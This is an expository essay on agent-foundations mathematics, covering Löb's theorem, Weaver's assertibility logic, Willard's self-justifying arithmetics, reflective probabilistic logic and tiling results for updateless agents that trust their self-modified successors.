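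Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem can arise for any agent with enough trust in its successor's reasoning, even if that reasoning doesn't use formal proofs. *Vingean Reflection*, their 2015 paper on how an agent can reason reliably about much more intelligent versions of itself, uses the paradox to illustrate what can go wrong when a system trusts its own reasoning too much. An agent can fail by trusting its successors too little to make obviously good changes, or by trusting them so much that it never does anything itself. Any proposed way round Löb's theorem therefore has to pass the button test as well. By 2014, a system that replaces proofs with probabilities had failed it in almost the same way.

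## Logics that affirm their own soundness

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory that obeys D1 to D3 cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. This leaves two approaches. The first is for the theory to prove that all its theorems have some property weaker than truth, which Nik Weaver tried in the 2013 paper that introduced the machine M and its assistant. The second is to use a theory that lacks something Löb's proof requires. Seth Ahrenbach tried this by dropping D3, and the logician Dan Willard by weakening arithmetic.

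### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's weaker property is assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, or warrant. In mathematics, a warrant is a proof in the informal sense, meaning an argument that compels us to accept its conclusion, rather than a derivation in a fixed formal system.

Write Wφ for "φ is assertible". Like the box, W applies to the codes of sentences, and these sentences may themselves contain W. Weaver gives it six axioms:

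1. W(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ Wφ ∨ Wψ.
2. W(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ Wφ ∧ Wψ.
3. If Wφ(n) for some n, then W(for some n, φ(n)).
4. W(for every n, φ(n)) ↔ for every n, Wφ(n).
5. W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).
6. φ → Wφ.

Axiom 4 is the main advantage over provability, which does not satisfy it. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver says that if every instance of a general statement is warranted, then the general statement is too.

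Axiom 6 is the capture law, φ → Wφ. Weaver defends it by stipulating that any proof must be recognisable as a proof, so a proof of φ also shows that φ has a proof. He deliberately omits the converse, the release law Wφ → φ, because accepting it would certify all proofs at once, including proofs that use the release law. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) rejects even the single instance "if 0 = 1 is assertible, then 0 = 1". Weaver grants that a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but argues that "outrageous" does not entail "false" and that we have no outside guarantee that the axioms we come to accept will always be consistent.

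The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "φ or not φ". If the validity of each of two supposed proofs depends on that of the other, it may be impossible to settle whether either sentence is assertible. Sentences of ordinary arithmetic, which do not contain W, keep the classical law.

### The liar sentence

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to ¬WL, "L is not assertible". Weaver's axioms give:

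1. ¬L. If L held, then ¬WL would follow from the definition of L, and WL from capture.
2. W¬L, from line 1 by capture.
3. WL → W⊥, because if L and ¬L are both assertible, so is a contradiction.

Line 1 states that "L is not assertible" leads to a contradiction. In classical logic we could conclude that L is assertible, and then W⊥ by line 3. In intuitionistic logic we can't, so the argument stops. Adding the release law would produce an outright contradiction, because WL → L and line 1 give ¬WL, which is L, and L contradicts line 1.

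Adding only the axiom ¬W⊥, "no contradiction is assertible", has the same effect. Line 3 then gives ¬WL, which is L, so the system refutes ¬W⊥. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proves the same result for a later system and interprets it constructively to mean that we cannot rule out that a falsehood is assertible.

### What the system proves about itself

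Let T be a theory that contains PA, and let T* be T with the predicate W, its six axioms, and induction for formulas that contain W. T* also has a "jump axiom", which states that every axiom listed so far is assertible. The jump axiom is needed because capture gives this only for each axiom separately, not for all of them in a single sentence. In the rest of this discussion of Weaver, the box stands for provability in T*.

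**First theorem.** T* proves "for every φ, if T* proves φ, then Wφ". It also proves that the consistency of T* is assertible.

The first half is an induction on the lines of a proof, carried out in T*. The axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom is assertible by capture. Axioms 4 and 5 ensure that each inference from assertible lines gives an assertible line. For the second half, Weaver reuses his earlier argument that coherent quantified belief is impossible. T* proves that, for every g, it has a proof of "g does not code a contradiction in T*". Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by axiom 4 so is the general statement that T* is consistent.

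Every instance of the soundness schema for T* is also assertible. Since □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, it either holds or fails. If it holds, then Wφ by the first theorem. If it fails, then W¬□φ by capture. In both cases W(□φ → φ) follows. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because T* cannot infer □φ → φ from W(□φ → φ).

T* proves no sentence of ordinary arithmetic that T does not prove. Any model of T becomes a model of T* if we declare every sentence assertible, so if an arithmetic sentence φ is false in some model of T, it is also false in some model of T*. This also shows that the axioms constrain assertibility very little, since they are compatible with "0 = 1" being assertible.

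The second theorem is that if T is sound and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T* proves none of φ, Wφ, WWφ, and so on.

The proof marks sentences as false in stages. At stage 0 it marks the false sentences of arithmetic, but no sentence of the form Wφ. At each later stage it marks Wφ if φ was marked at the previous stage. It marks "φ or ψ" once both halves are marked, and similarly for "and", "every" and "some". It marks an implication φ → ψ if there is a stage at which ψ is marked and φ is not. Capture is therefore never marked, because Wφ is marked only after φ is. But the release law is marked at once for any false φ, since at stage 0 φ is marked and Wφ is not. If T is sound, no axiom of T* is ever marked, and modus ponens never leads from unmarked sentences to a marked one.

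### Does "assertible" license action?

Weaver then changes the action criterion so that whenever φ is sufficient grounds for an action, Wφ is too. M may now act when its assistant signals success, because Wφ follows from "φ is provable". It may act on "φ, or φ is provable", because Wφ follows from either half. It may also act on a proof that every instance of a statement is provable.

The first theorem leads only from □φ to Wφ, so the rule does not permit simply deleting boxes. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting the boxes from that theorem would leave "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

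Neither PA nor PA* can prove that the Goodstein machine's bell will always ring. But PA proves that, for each number, it has a proof that the bell will ring. PA* therefore proves that the general claim is assertible, so an agent that uses PA* may deliver the machine.

In the interview, Weaver uses the example of building a spaceship instead of M's action. Once a reliable program reports a proof that the ship won't blow up, he accepts "it is warranted that the ship won't blow up" as permission to build it.

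An agent that follows the new rule builds the ship without being able to conclude that the ship is safe, because on Weaver's account nobody is entitled to infer in general that a statement is true because it is assertible. The agent cannot rule out that "0 = 1" is assertible, in which case every claim about the ship would be assertible too. The second theorem justifies the rule, and the designer proves it from outside the system, on the assumption that T is sound.

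Consistency alone does not make the agent safe. Let T be U, the theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent". U* is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency, and the first theorem then gives W⊥. It is therefore a theorem that 0 = 1 is assertible, as Weaver points out, so the agent may do anything.

Even Σ1-soundness falls short. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA proves some false 'sometime' claim". T is Σ1-sound, which we can show by supposing the opposite:

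1. T proves a false "sometime" claim. Let π be its negation, a true "never" claim.
2. PA + π then refutes T's extra axiom, so it proves that every "sometime" claim provable in PA is true.
3. In particular, PA + π proves that PA does not prove ¬π, which means that PA + π is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem PA + π is inconsistent. This is impossible, because PA is sound and π is true.

Yet T* proves W⊥. According to T*'s extra axiom, PA proves a false "sometime" claim. That claim is assertible because it has a proof, and its negation is assertible by capture, so ⊥ is assertible too. For harm that must never occur, an agent that acts on Wφ therefore needs a more reliable theory than one that acts on a proof that a proof exists. Σ1-soundness was enough for the second agent, however many layers of proof it allows.

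### Handing over to a successor

All this concerns assistants that only report proofs. Weaver's simplest suggestion for handling successors is to turn them into assistants, either by forbidding the second agent to act or by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

If the successor has to act, an agent can build one that accepts fewer Ws in front of the goal. For example, an agent that accepts nine Ws can build a successor that accepts only eight, because whatever the successor proves is assertible, which adds the ninth W. That successor can build one that accepts seven. The chain is finite because each successor accepts one fewer W, and the second theorem covers every agent in it.

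For an endless chain Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The nth agent has to prove that its action leads to the goal with κₙ Ws in front. Every agent uses the same theory, and Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He assumes that versions of both his theorems hold for the enlarged theory. They can't both hold. The enlarged theory proves:

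1. For every n, "κ₁ ≥ n" is provable, from the first n equations.
2. For every n, W(κ₁ ≥ n), by the first theorem.
3. W(for every n, κ₁ ≥ n), by axiom 4.
4. W⊥, because arithmetic refutes the sentence inside W in line 3.

Every goal is then assertible, so every action meets the criterion, including the action of an agent that always leaves the button for its successor to press. The equations are harmless in an ordinary theory because each proof can use only finitely many of them, but Axiom 4 lets T* use them all at once.

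Weaver told MIRI that, of the approaches then available, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism to his own. He also said that something essential seemed to be missing from the description of the problem.

### Agents that do not always know what they know

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". The best-known logic of knowledge, S5, includes these principles:

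- Distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ).
- Truth: Kφ → φ.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ.
- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ.

One can derive positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, from these. Necessitation, distribution and positive introspection are D1, D2 and D3 with K in place of the box. If the agent can also consider sentences about her own knowledge, such as "if I know this sentence, then φ", Löb's theorem follows. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom, the agent then knows every φ, true or false. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way. It has no truth axiom, but it includes belief consistency, ¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ), which together with Löb's theorem implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

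One could instead keep Löb's theorem and give up the truth axiom. The result is what the logician Raymond Smullyan called a modest reasoner, who trusts her particular conclusions but makes no general claim about their accuracy. Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom, because hardly any philosopher would call a false belief knowledge. He drops positive introspection, and also negative introspection, because positive introspection would follow from it. He keeps distribution, belief consistency and necessitation, and adds an axiom that the agent believes whatever she knows. Under a further axiom, "reasonable belief", an agent who believes φ does not believe that she fails to know φ. A second version of the logic weakens this axiom, requiring only that she does not *know* that she fails to know φ.

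The resulting agent knows only truths and avoids contradictory beliefs, but she may know something without knowing that she knows it. This plausibly describes a cautious person. She doesn't claim that all her beliefs amount to knowledge, a principle that Ahrenbach rejects as overconfident.

Blocking Löb's theorem does not make the logic safe, however. The argument that ruled out Weaver's release law uses no introspection, and it applies to knowledge too. Let L be equivalent to "the agent does not know L":

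1. KL → L, by the truth axiom.
2. KL → ¬KL, from line 1 and the definition of L.
3. ¬KL, from line 2.
4. L, from line 3 and the definition of L.
5. KL, from line 4 by necessitation, which contradicts line 3.

Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can consider such sentences, so his axioms for knowledge are inconsistent for the agents he has in mind. His definition of "Löb-safe" requires only that a logic lack one ingredient of Löb's proof, and it does not rule out this shorter argument.

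The axioms for belief alone are consistent even with self-reference. The proof defines the agent's beliefs in stages. At stage 0 she believes whatever would be true if she believed nothing, and at each later stage she believes whatever would be true if her beliefs were those of the stage before. Her beliefs are consistent and closed under logic at every stage. A theorem whose proof uses necessitation k times is true from stage k onwards, so no contradiction is a theorem.

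Such an agent can affirm that her beliefs are consistent. But A1 needs to rely on a successor's proofs to approve it, and the logic of belief has no axiom of the form Bφ → φ. A designer also cannot leave out D3 when the agent's beliefs are the theorems of PA, because provability in PA obeys it.

### Arithmetic without multiplication

Willard weakened the arithmetic instead. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) calls a theory self-justifying if it is consistent and proves its own consistency. Adding the axiom "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms and this sentence" to a theory lets it prove its own consistency, but makes most theories, including PA, inconsistent.

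Willard's exceptions describe addition and multiplication as relations. Each theory has a formula for "x times y is z" and can check it for particular numbers, but does not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that such a z exists for every x and y.

Growth rates suggest why this matters. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with about n binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with about 2ⁿ. Gödel's argument needs a number that codes a statement about that very number, so the number has to be large compared with the text that defines it. Repeated squaring produces such numbers from short definitions, but repeated doubling doesn't. Willard offers this as an intuition, not a proof.

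How much arithmetic a theory must give up to affirm its own consistency depends on what counts as a proof. Some theories in which addition is total can affirm their consistency for semantic tableaux, a proof method that takes sentences apart and has no modus ponens, but natural theories in which multiplication is total cannot. A theory must give up more to affirm its consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens. Results of Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay show that natural theories cannot do this if they prove even that every number has a successor.

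Willard's consistency axioms refer to themselves, which makes them look artificial. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example. Its axioms assert the existence of each finite ordinal separately, but not that every ordinal has a next one. Any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, and these have a finite model, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction. Pakhomov shows that the theory can use a version of this argument to prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

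Many of Willard's systems can still prove every "never" claim that PA proves, once we rewrite it with relations in place of functions. If an agent's goal is that harm never occurs, these systems can therefore certify every action that PA could. They are much weaker on claims of the form "for every number, something eventually happens", and a theory that can't prove that every number has a successor is of little use to the makers of the Goodstein machine.

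The greater disappointment is that T cannot derive the truth of its provable "never" claims from its own consistency, as stronger theories can. The derivation requires T to prove that every true "sometime" claim has a proof, but in a weak theory the code of that proof may be a number that T cannot prove to exist. No other derivation can work for all "never" claims. Let G be the sentence "T does not prove G", which is a "never" claim. If T proved "if G is provable, then G", the five-line argument about knowledge would apply, with provability in place of K, and T would be inconsistent. The argument requires only the diagonal lemma, which according to Pakhomov holds even in a theory weaker than Q, and the ability to confirm a proof that exists, which Willard's theories have.

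A1 could therefore use one of these theories and prove that its successor's theory is consistent, but still be unable to conclude in general that what the successor proves safe is safe. Willard compares the self-referential axiom to an instinctive faith in one's own consistency and grants that this is less than a proof. The evidence that such a theory is consistent is a proof Willard gives outside the theory.

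### Deciding in a weak theory, reasoning in a strong one

*Trivial Mathematics as a Path Forward*, a forum post written after Willard's death, argues that the part of an AI that makes decisions need not be as powerful as the part that reasons. It suggests that decision theory could then use a Willard-style theory that proves its own consistency, while the rest of the system uses ordinary mathematics.

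A designer could let the decision-maker rely on the reasoner's proofs of "never" claims. If φ is a "never" claim, then the conditional "if PA proves φ, then φ" is also a "never" claim, and it is true if PA is consistent. Willard's method allows true "never" claims as axioms, so the designer could add this conditional. The decision-maker could then take an action whenever the reasoner outputs a PA proof that the action never causes harm.

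But an agent that uses PA plus "PA is consistent" can already do that, and it keeps all of arithmetic. The weak theory adds a statement of its own consistency, which would matter only if it helped the decision-maker approve a successor with the same decision-maker. This statement does not supply the general trust that A1's natural argument uses, by the argument about G. A narrower set of safety claims might escape the argument about G, but the post does not propose one.

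A commenter doubted that the problem had much to do with metamathematics, arguing that AI systems are finite and that engineers already search enormous spaces of possibilities with automated solvers, so checking a system's behaviour might be a similar task. The author replied that the difficulty arises when an AI designs a more powerful successor and wants to be sure that its values have not drifted. The AI would have this assurance if it could prove that its own framework and the successor's contain no contradiction when combined, and if the values were part of that framework.

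That reply relies heavily on consistency. A successor can acquire new goals without contradicting anything its creator believes, unless the creator's axioms already state what the successor will want. In that case, those axioms need checking. The author put little weight on the scenario and expressed strong doubts about almost every part of it, especially provable values.

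## Agents that reason with probabilities

Every agent so far has acted on proofs, which either exist or don't. An agent that accepts "if φ is provable, then φ" commits fully to φ as soon as it learns that a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove that implication only for sentences it already proves. A reasoner with degrees of belief can commit to less. As the rain forecast example showed, it can trust an estimate without being certain of the outcome. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning but, as Demski and colleagues note, he did not show that any such agent tiles.

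### Probabilities for sentences

Let P be a function that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1. P is coherent if it obeys these rules:

- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).
- Tautologies get 1 and contradictions get 0.
- Logically equivalent sentences get the same number.

A coherent P corresponds to a probability distribution over models, in which P(φ) is the probability of drawing a model where φ is true. To draw a model, we go through all sentences in turn. Whenever the sentences chosen so far imply neither φ nor ¬φ, we add one of the two, choosing φ with its conditional probability given those sentences. The result is a complete and consistent theory, which has a model.

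If a reasoner accepts a theory T, P also gives every axiom of T probability 1. All of T's theorems then get 1, and every sentence T refutes gets 0. The reasoner can give intermediate probabilities to sentences that T leaves undecided. For example, someone who accepts PA can give PA's consistency a probability of 99 per cent, even though PA neither proves nor refutes it.

For "never" claims about ordinary computations, such a reasoner needs only a consistent T. If a claim of this kind is false, T refutes it and P gives it probability 0, so any "never" claim with a probability above 0 is true. But this P assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, however long its proof, which no real machine could do.

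### The reflection principle

The reasoner must be able to consider its own probabilities to trust itself or a copy of itself, so we add a symbol for P to the language. We write P('φ') when the symbol occurs inside a sentence, and P(φ) for the probability the reasoner actually assigns to φ.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how far the symbol can match the function. They wanted a substitute for the truth predicate that Tarski's theorem forbids. One existing remedy leaves paradoxical sentences undefined. According to a passage quoted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), it also leaves many harmless sentences undefined, and the language has no predicate for picking them out.

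The obvious requirement is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why no coherent P can meet it. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 1. By the requirement, P(G) < 1 if and only if P(P('G') < 1) = 1. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 1, P(G) < 1 if and only if P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.

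The four authors therefore keep only one direction:

The **reflection principle** is that, for every sentence φ and all rational a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The reasoner knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places but may not know them exactly. This inexactness is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let G now be equivalent to P('G') < 0.7.

1. If P(G) were above 0.7, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain that G is false. P(G) would be 0.
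2. If P(G) were below 0.7, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain of G. P(G) would be 1.
3. So P(G) is 0.7.

The reasoner is certain that P('G') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on, but it is only 70 per cent sure that P('G') is below 0.7. The strict inequalities matter because every open interval around 0.7 contains numbers on both sides of it. If the principle allowed closed intervals, we could set both a and b to 0.7, and the reasoner would be certain that P('G') is exactly 0.7. It would then be certain that G is false, which brings the contradiction back.

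### Why such a reasoner exists

The existence proof looks for a probability function that describes itself correctly.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions for the enlarged language that give T's axioms probability 1. Any average of two members of A is also a member, and A is compact.
2. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of members of A that are certain of every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b about P. These functions describe P correctly, but need not resemble it.
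3. f(P) is never empty. We can take a model of T, interpret the new symbol as P, and give probability 1 to whatever is true in that model. Averages of members of f(P) are also members.
4. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, where each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n. Those Qₙ are certain that this holds, so Q is too. Therefore Q is in f(P).
5. By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, some P belongs to f(P). This P obeys the reflection principle.

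Line 4 also depends on the intervals being open. With a closed interval, P(φ) could equal an endpoint while every Pₙ(φ) lay just outside the interval. No program can compute P, for the same reason that ruled out a computable version of Payor's lemma with exact probabilities.

The paper concludes that Tarski's limit comes, in a way, from requiring perfect precision, and that allowing a tiny error is enough to avoid the liar paradox. But the reasoner it describes is still certain of some falsehoods.

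### What the reasoner believes about itself

Let G again be equivalent to P('G') < 1. By the reflection principle, P(G) is 1, since any smaller value would make the reasoner certain of G. Let R be the sentence that P is coherent and obeys the reflection principle. Now reason in T, and suppose that R and G are both true.

1. P('G') < 1, so P('G') < b for some rational b below 1.
2. By the reflection principle, P gives the sentence "P('G') < b" probability 1.
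3. That sentence implies G, so by coherence P('G') = 1, which contradicts line 1.

So R implies ¬G, and since P(G) = 1, P(R) = 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that R is false, even though R is true. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a result of this kind. The argument here leaves open whether a weaker principle could be true of P, affirmed by the reasoner, and still useful.

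The reasoner also has a false belief about the probability of the same G. It is certain that P('G') is below 1, and therefore that the gap between them is larger than 1/n for *some* positive integer n. Yet for each particular n, it is certain that the gap is smaller than 1/n. No standard model satisfies all of these beliefs, so the lottery draws only non-standard ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states this result and credits it to Fallenstein. Yudkowsky reported the same defect in every infinite chain of theories in which each theory proves the next one sound.

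### The button again

A reasoner that is certain something happens on some day, but certain for each day that it doesn't happen then, is likely to fail the button test. Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox does return in this logic. Let B(n) be the sentence "the agent presses the button on day n or later", and give the agent this rule:

On day n, press the button if P(B(n + 1)) is below 0.99. Otherwise, wait.

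Since P is not computable, assume that an oracle supplies its values. Suppose P(B(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.

1. P(B(n + 1)) is also below 0.99, because B(n + 1) implies B(n).
2. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that P('B(n + 1)') is below 0.99.
3. It is therefore certain that the agent presses the button on day n, so P(B(n)) = 1. This contradicts the supposition.

So P(B(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and the agent waits forever. The designer can't prevent this by requiring more confidence, because the agent still waits forever if 0.99 is replaced with 1. The failure also doesn't require a special axiom about trusting successors, since the reflection principle already gives the agent enough confidence in what tomorrow's agent will do.

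*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar failure in a related construction, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle has to treat it as certain that an agent will eventually press the button, but it doesn't have to predict a press on any given day. Agents that rely on it may therefore never press the button, although other outcomes are possible.

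### Trusting a later estimate

A machine cannot know every theorem, so its probabilities must improve as it computes. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), gives an algorithm for this, but it is far too slow to run in practice. The algorithm treats each sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

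One consequence is a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner assumes that it will later give φ a probability above p, then on that assumption it gives φ a probability of at least p today. The error in this bound shrinks to zero as the days go by, and φ may be a different sentence each day.

Suppose that on day 100 the reasoner thinks its estimate for φ on day 200 is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. Its estimate today should then be about 0.6, the average. Let H be the sentence "on day 200, the price of φ is above 0.8". A share in H costs 0.50 today, so self-trust requires a share in "φ and H" to cost at least 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40.

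If a share in "φ and H" costs only 0.35, a trader can buy one and sell 0.8 of a share in H for 0.40, which leaves 0.05. If H turns out false, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 0.05. If H turns out true, the trader owes 0.80 but can sell the share in "φ and H" for more than that, since φ now costs more than 0.80. The trader gains either way, even if nobody ever finds out whether φ is true.

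A market that kept making this mistake would lose an unlimited amount, which the requirement forbids. But a market can make the mistake finitely many times, because its total loss is then finite, so self-trust holds only in the limit. The theorem does not give a date by which the errors are small, and an agent that rewrites itself on day 100 may do so because of one of them.

The exact statement also has to blur the condition "above p" slightly, counting estimates just over p only in part, again to avoid the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "on day 200, my probability for L is not above 0.7". If the reasoner assumes that this probability will be above 0.7, then L is false, and the reasoner should give L a probability of 0, not 0.7. With the blurred condition, the theorem requires only that the reasoner learn not to expect estimates noticeably above 0.7 for sentences like L.

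The theory behind the market has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be sound. For example, it could be U, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The price of "a search for a contradiction in PA succeeds" would then approach 1, and the reasoner would trust its later self on this claim as much as on any other. Self-trust is a relation between the reasoner's current and later beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that either are true.

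### Agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that maximises expected utility would ever want to rewrite itself, rather than whether it can prove a rewrite safe. In their model, a policy chooses an action for each observation the agent might make, and memories count as part of the observation. A self-modifying action forces the policy to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same but modifies nothing, as when a robot only pretends to resolder its own circuits. An agent tiles if it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

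Many agents fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that decides using its current information refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have rewritten itself to pay if it could.

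Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent evaluates each action using the probabilities it started with, as if it were choosing a commitment in advance, so it pays. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses only the best response to the current observation, while UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory, and chooses again after being told that this is the second time. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times, but UDT 1.0 may choose red if it expects its other choice to be red.

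### The tiling results

The only assumption in the theorem for UDT 1.1 is fairness, which means that a policy's outward behaviour determines its expected utility. Any self-modifying policy has the same outward behaviour as some policy that leaves the agent unmodified, so the two are equally good and the agent has no reason to prefer self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in one step makes no later decisions that it would have to trust. They want the agent to trust choices it can't yet predict, as A1 had to.

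UDT 1.0 leaves choices for later. The first theorem about it adds a coordination assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good as what the agent would do. This assumption excludes the trap with the two buttons, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the paper describes it as "bold and unjustifiable".

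The main theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

- Limited self-modification: a rewrite fixes the response to one other observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
- Fine-grained fairness: a rewrite is worth exactly as much as its look-alike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.
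- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with its best present action.
- Faith in joint argmax: leaving the later response to "whichever is best" has at least as high an expected value as the best pair of present and later actions.

The proof compares a rewrite with actions that leave the agent unchanged. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as its look-alike combined with the forced response. That combination can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. By the faith assumption, the agent expects at least as much if the later response is whichever one is best. By coordination, this is the response UDT 1.0 would choose, and the agent knows it will follow UDT 1.0. So the rewrite is no better than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged.

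Suppose the later choice is between two chess moves that the agent estimates are worth 6 and 9. If the agent has not worked out which is better, and so expects only 7.5 from "whichever move is best", it will want to rewrite itself to play the second move. The faith assumption requires it to expect at least 9. Demski and colleagues admit that this is like knowing how good your next move will be before you know which move it is, and that it almost violates their requirement that later choices be unpredictable.

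An appendix proves a variant with a faith assumption about one choice at a time. This variant also requires the agent to be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best. The authors prefer the main version.

This argument resembles A1's argument for building A0. A1 knew from A0's program that A0 acts only on proofs, and it needed the soundness schema to conclude that those proofs are reliable. An expected-utility agent similarly knows its own decision procedure, and it relies on the faith assumption where A1 relied on the soundness schema. But the faith assumption concerns only what the agent expects of its later choices and doesn't require those expectations to be accurate. An agent that wrongly believes a factory is harmless can satisfy all five assumptions, build the factory, and see no reason to change itself. To conclude that an agent satisfying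 the assumptions is safe, an outside observer has to assume that its goals are good and its probabilities reasonably accurate.

The theory of belief also has a gap. The assumptions refer to the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which the reflection principle was designed to handle. Demski and colleagues suggest proving the theorem within that framework, but point out that the result would still be unrealistic because nobody can compute such a P.

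### Agents with limited time to think

A logical inductor seems a natural replacement because it is computable. However, UDT relies on early probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that honoured every commitment it would have made at the start would be acting on those unreliable probabilities.

Demski and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want instead by changing Omega's game. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. An updateless agent thus learns from evidence except where it would have done better by committing in advance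 to ignore it. Demski and colleagues want the same behaviour for facts learned by computation, but don't yet know how to define an "observation" there.

They do describe a partial remedy by Sam Eisenstat. On any day, a logical inductor has meaningful prices for only a limited set of sentences, and a full description of the next day's prices is too long to be one of them. Eisenstat assigns probabilities to such descriptions so that each day's change in prices becomes an ordinary update on new evidence. They conjecture that this and a few other conditions would yield a tiling theorem for computationally limited agents.

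The first theorem of *Tiling Without Omniscience* shows that if the faith assumption fails by at most ε, no rewrite looks more than ε better than leaving the agent unchanged. The paper then considers an agent that tests hypotheses about which actions yield high rewards. Under further conditions, this agent's average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero.

One of these conditions is that the agent's present and later choices are independent. Suppose action A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the later choice, and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whichever later choice the agent makes. But if the agent expects to make the later choice that yields 0.2 after A and the one that yields 0.8 after B, it will choose B. The paper offers two ways to drop the condition. One guarantees tiling only in a restricted class of situations, which may exclude the best outcome. The other commits the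 agent to keep trying every pair of actions, but less and less often.

Both create problems for safety. An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it never stops making mistakes, as happens if it misjudges a rewrite on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. That agent makes 1,000 mistakes in the first million rounds, and a single one may be enough to replace it permanently. The commitment to explore assumes that the average payoff of each pair of actions stays the same however often the agent tries that pair, which is false if one of the actions causes a disaster that can't be undone.

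### Must every action be proved safe?

Demski has lost interest in approaching tiling through Löb's theorem. In a forum discussion of the research programme, he argued that results about probabilities can be strong enough, with solutions that look less contrived, and that maximising expected value describes agents better. He considers it a mistake to demand a proof of safety for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they tile under the most reasonable assumptions available, and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem there.

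The last of those checks matters because small risks accumulate over many rewrites, which was the original reason for demanding proofs. When an agent acts on proofs, its risk lies in one assumption about its axioms, which is either true for all the rewrites or not. If an expected-utility agent's trust in its later choices is slightly wrong at each rewrite, we need to know how those errors add up.

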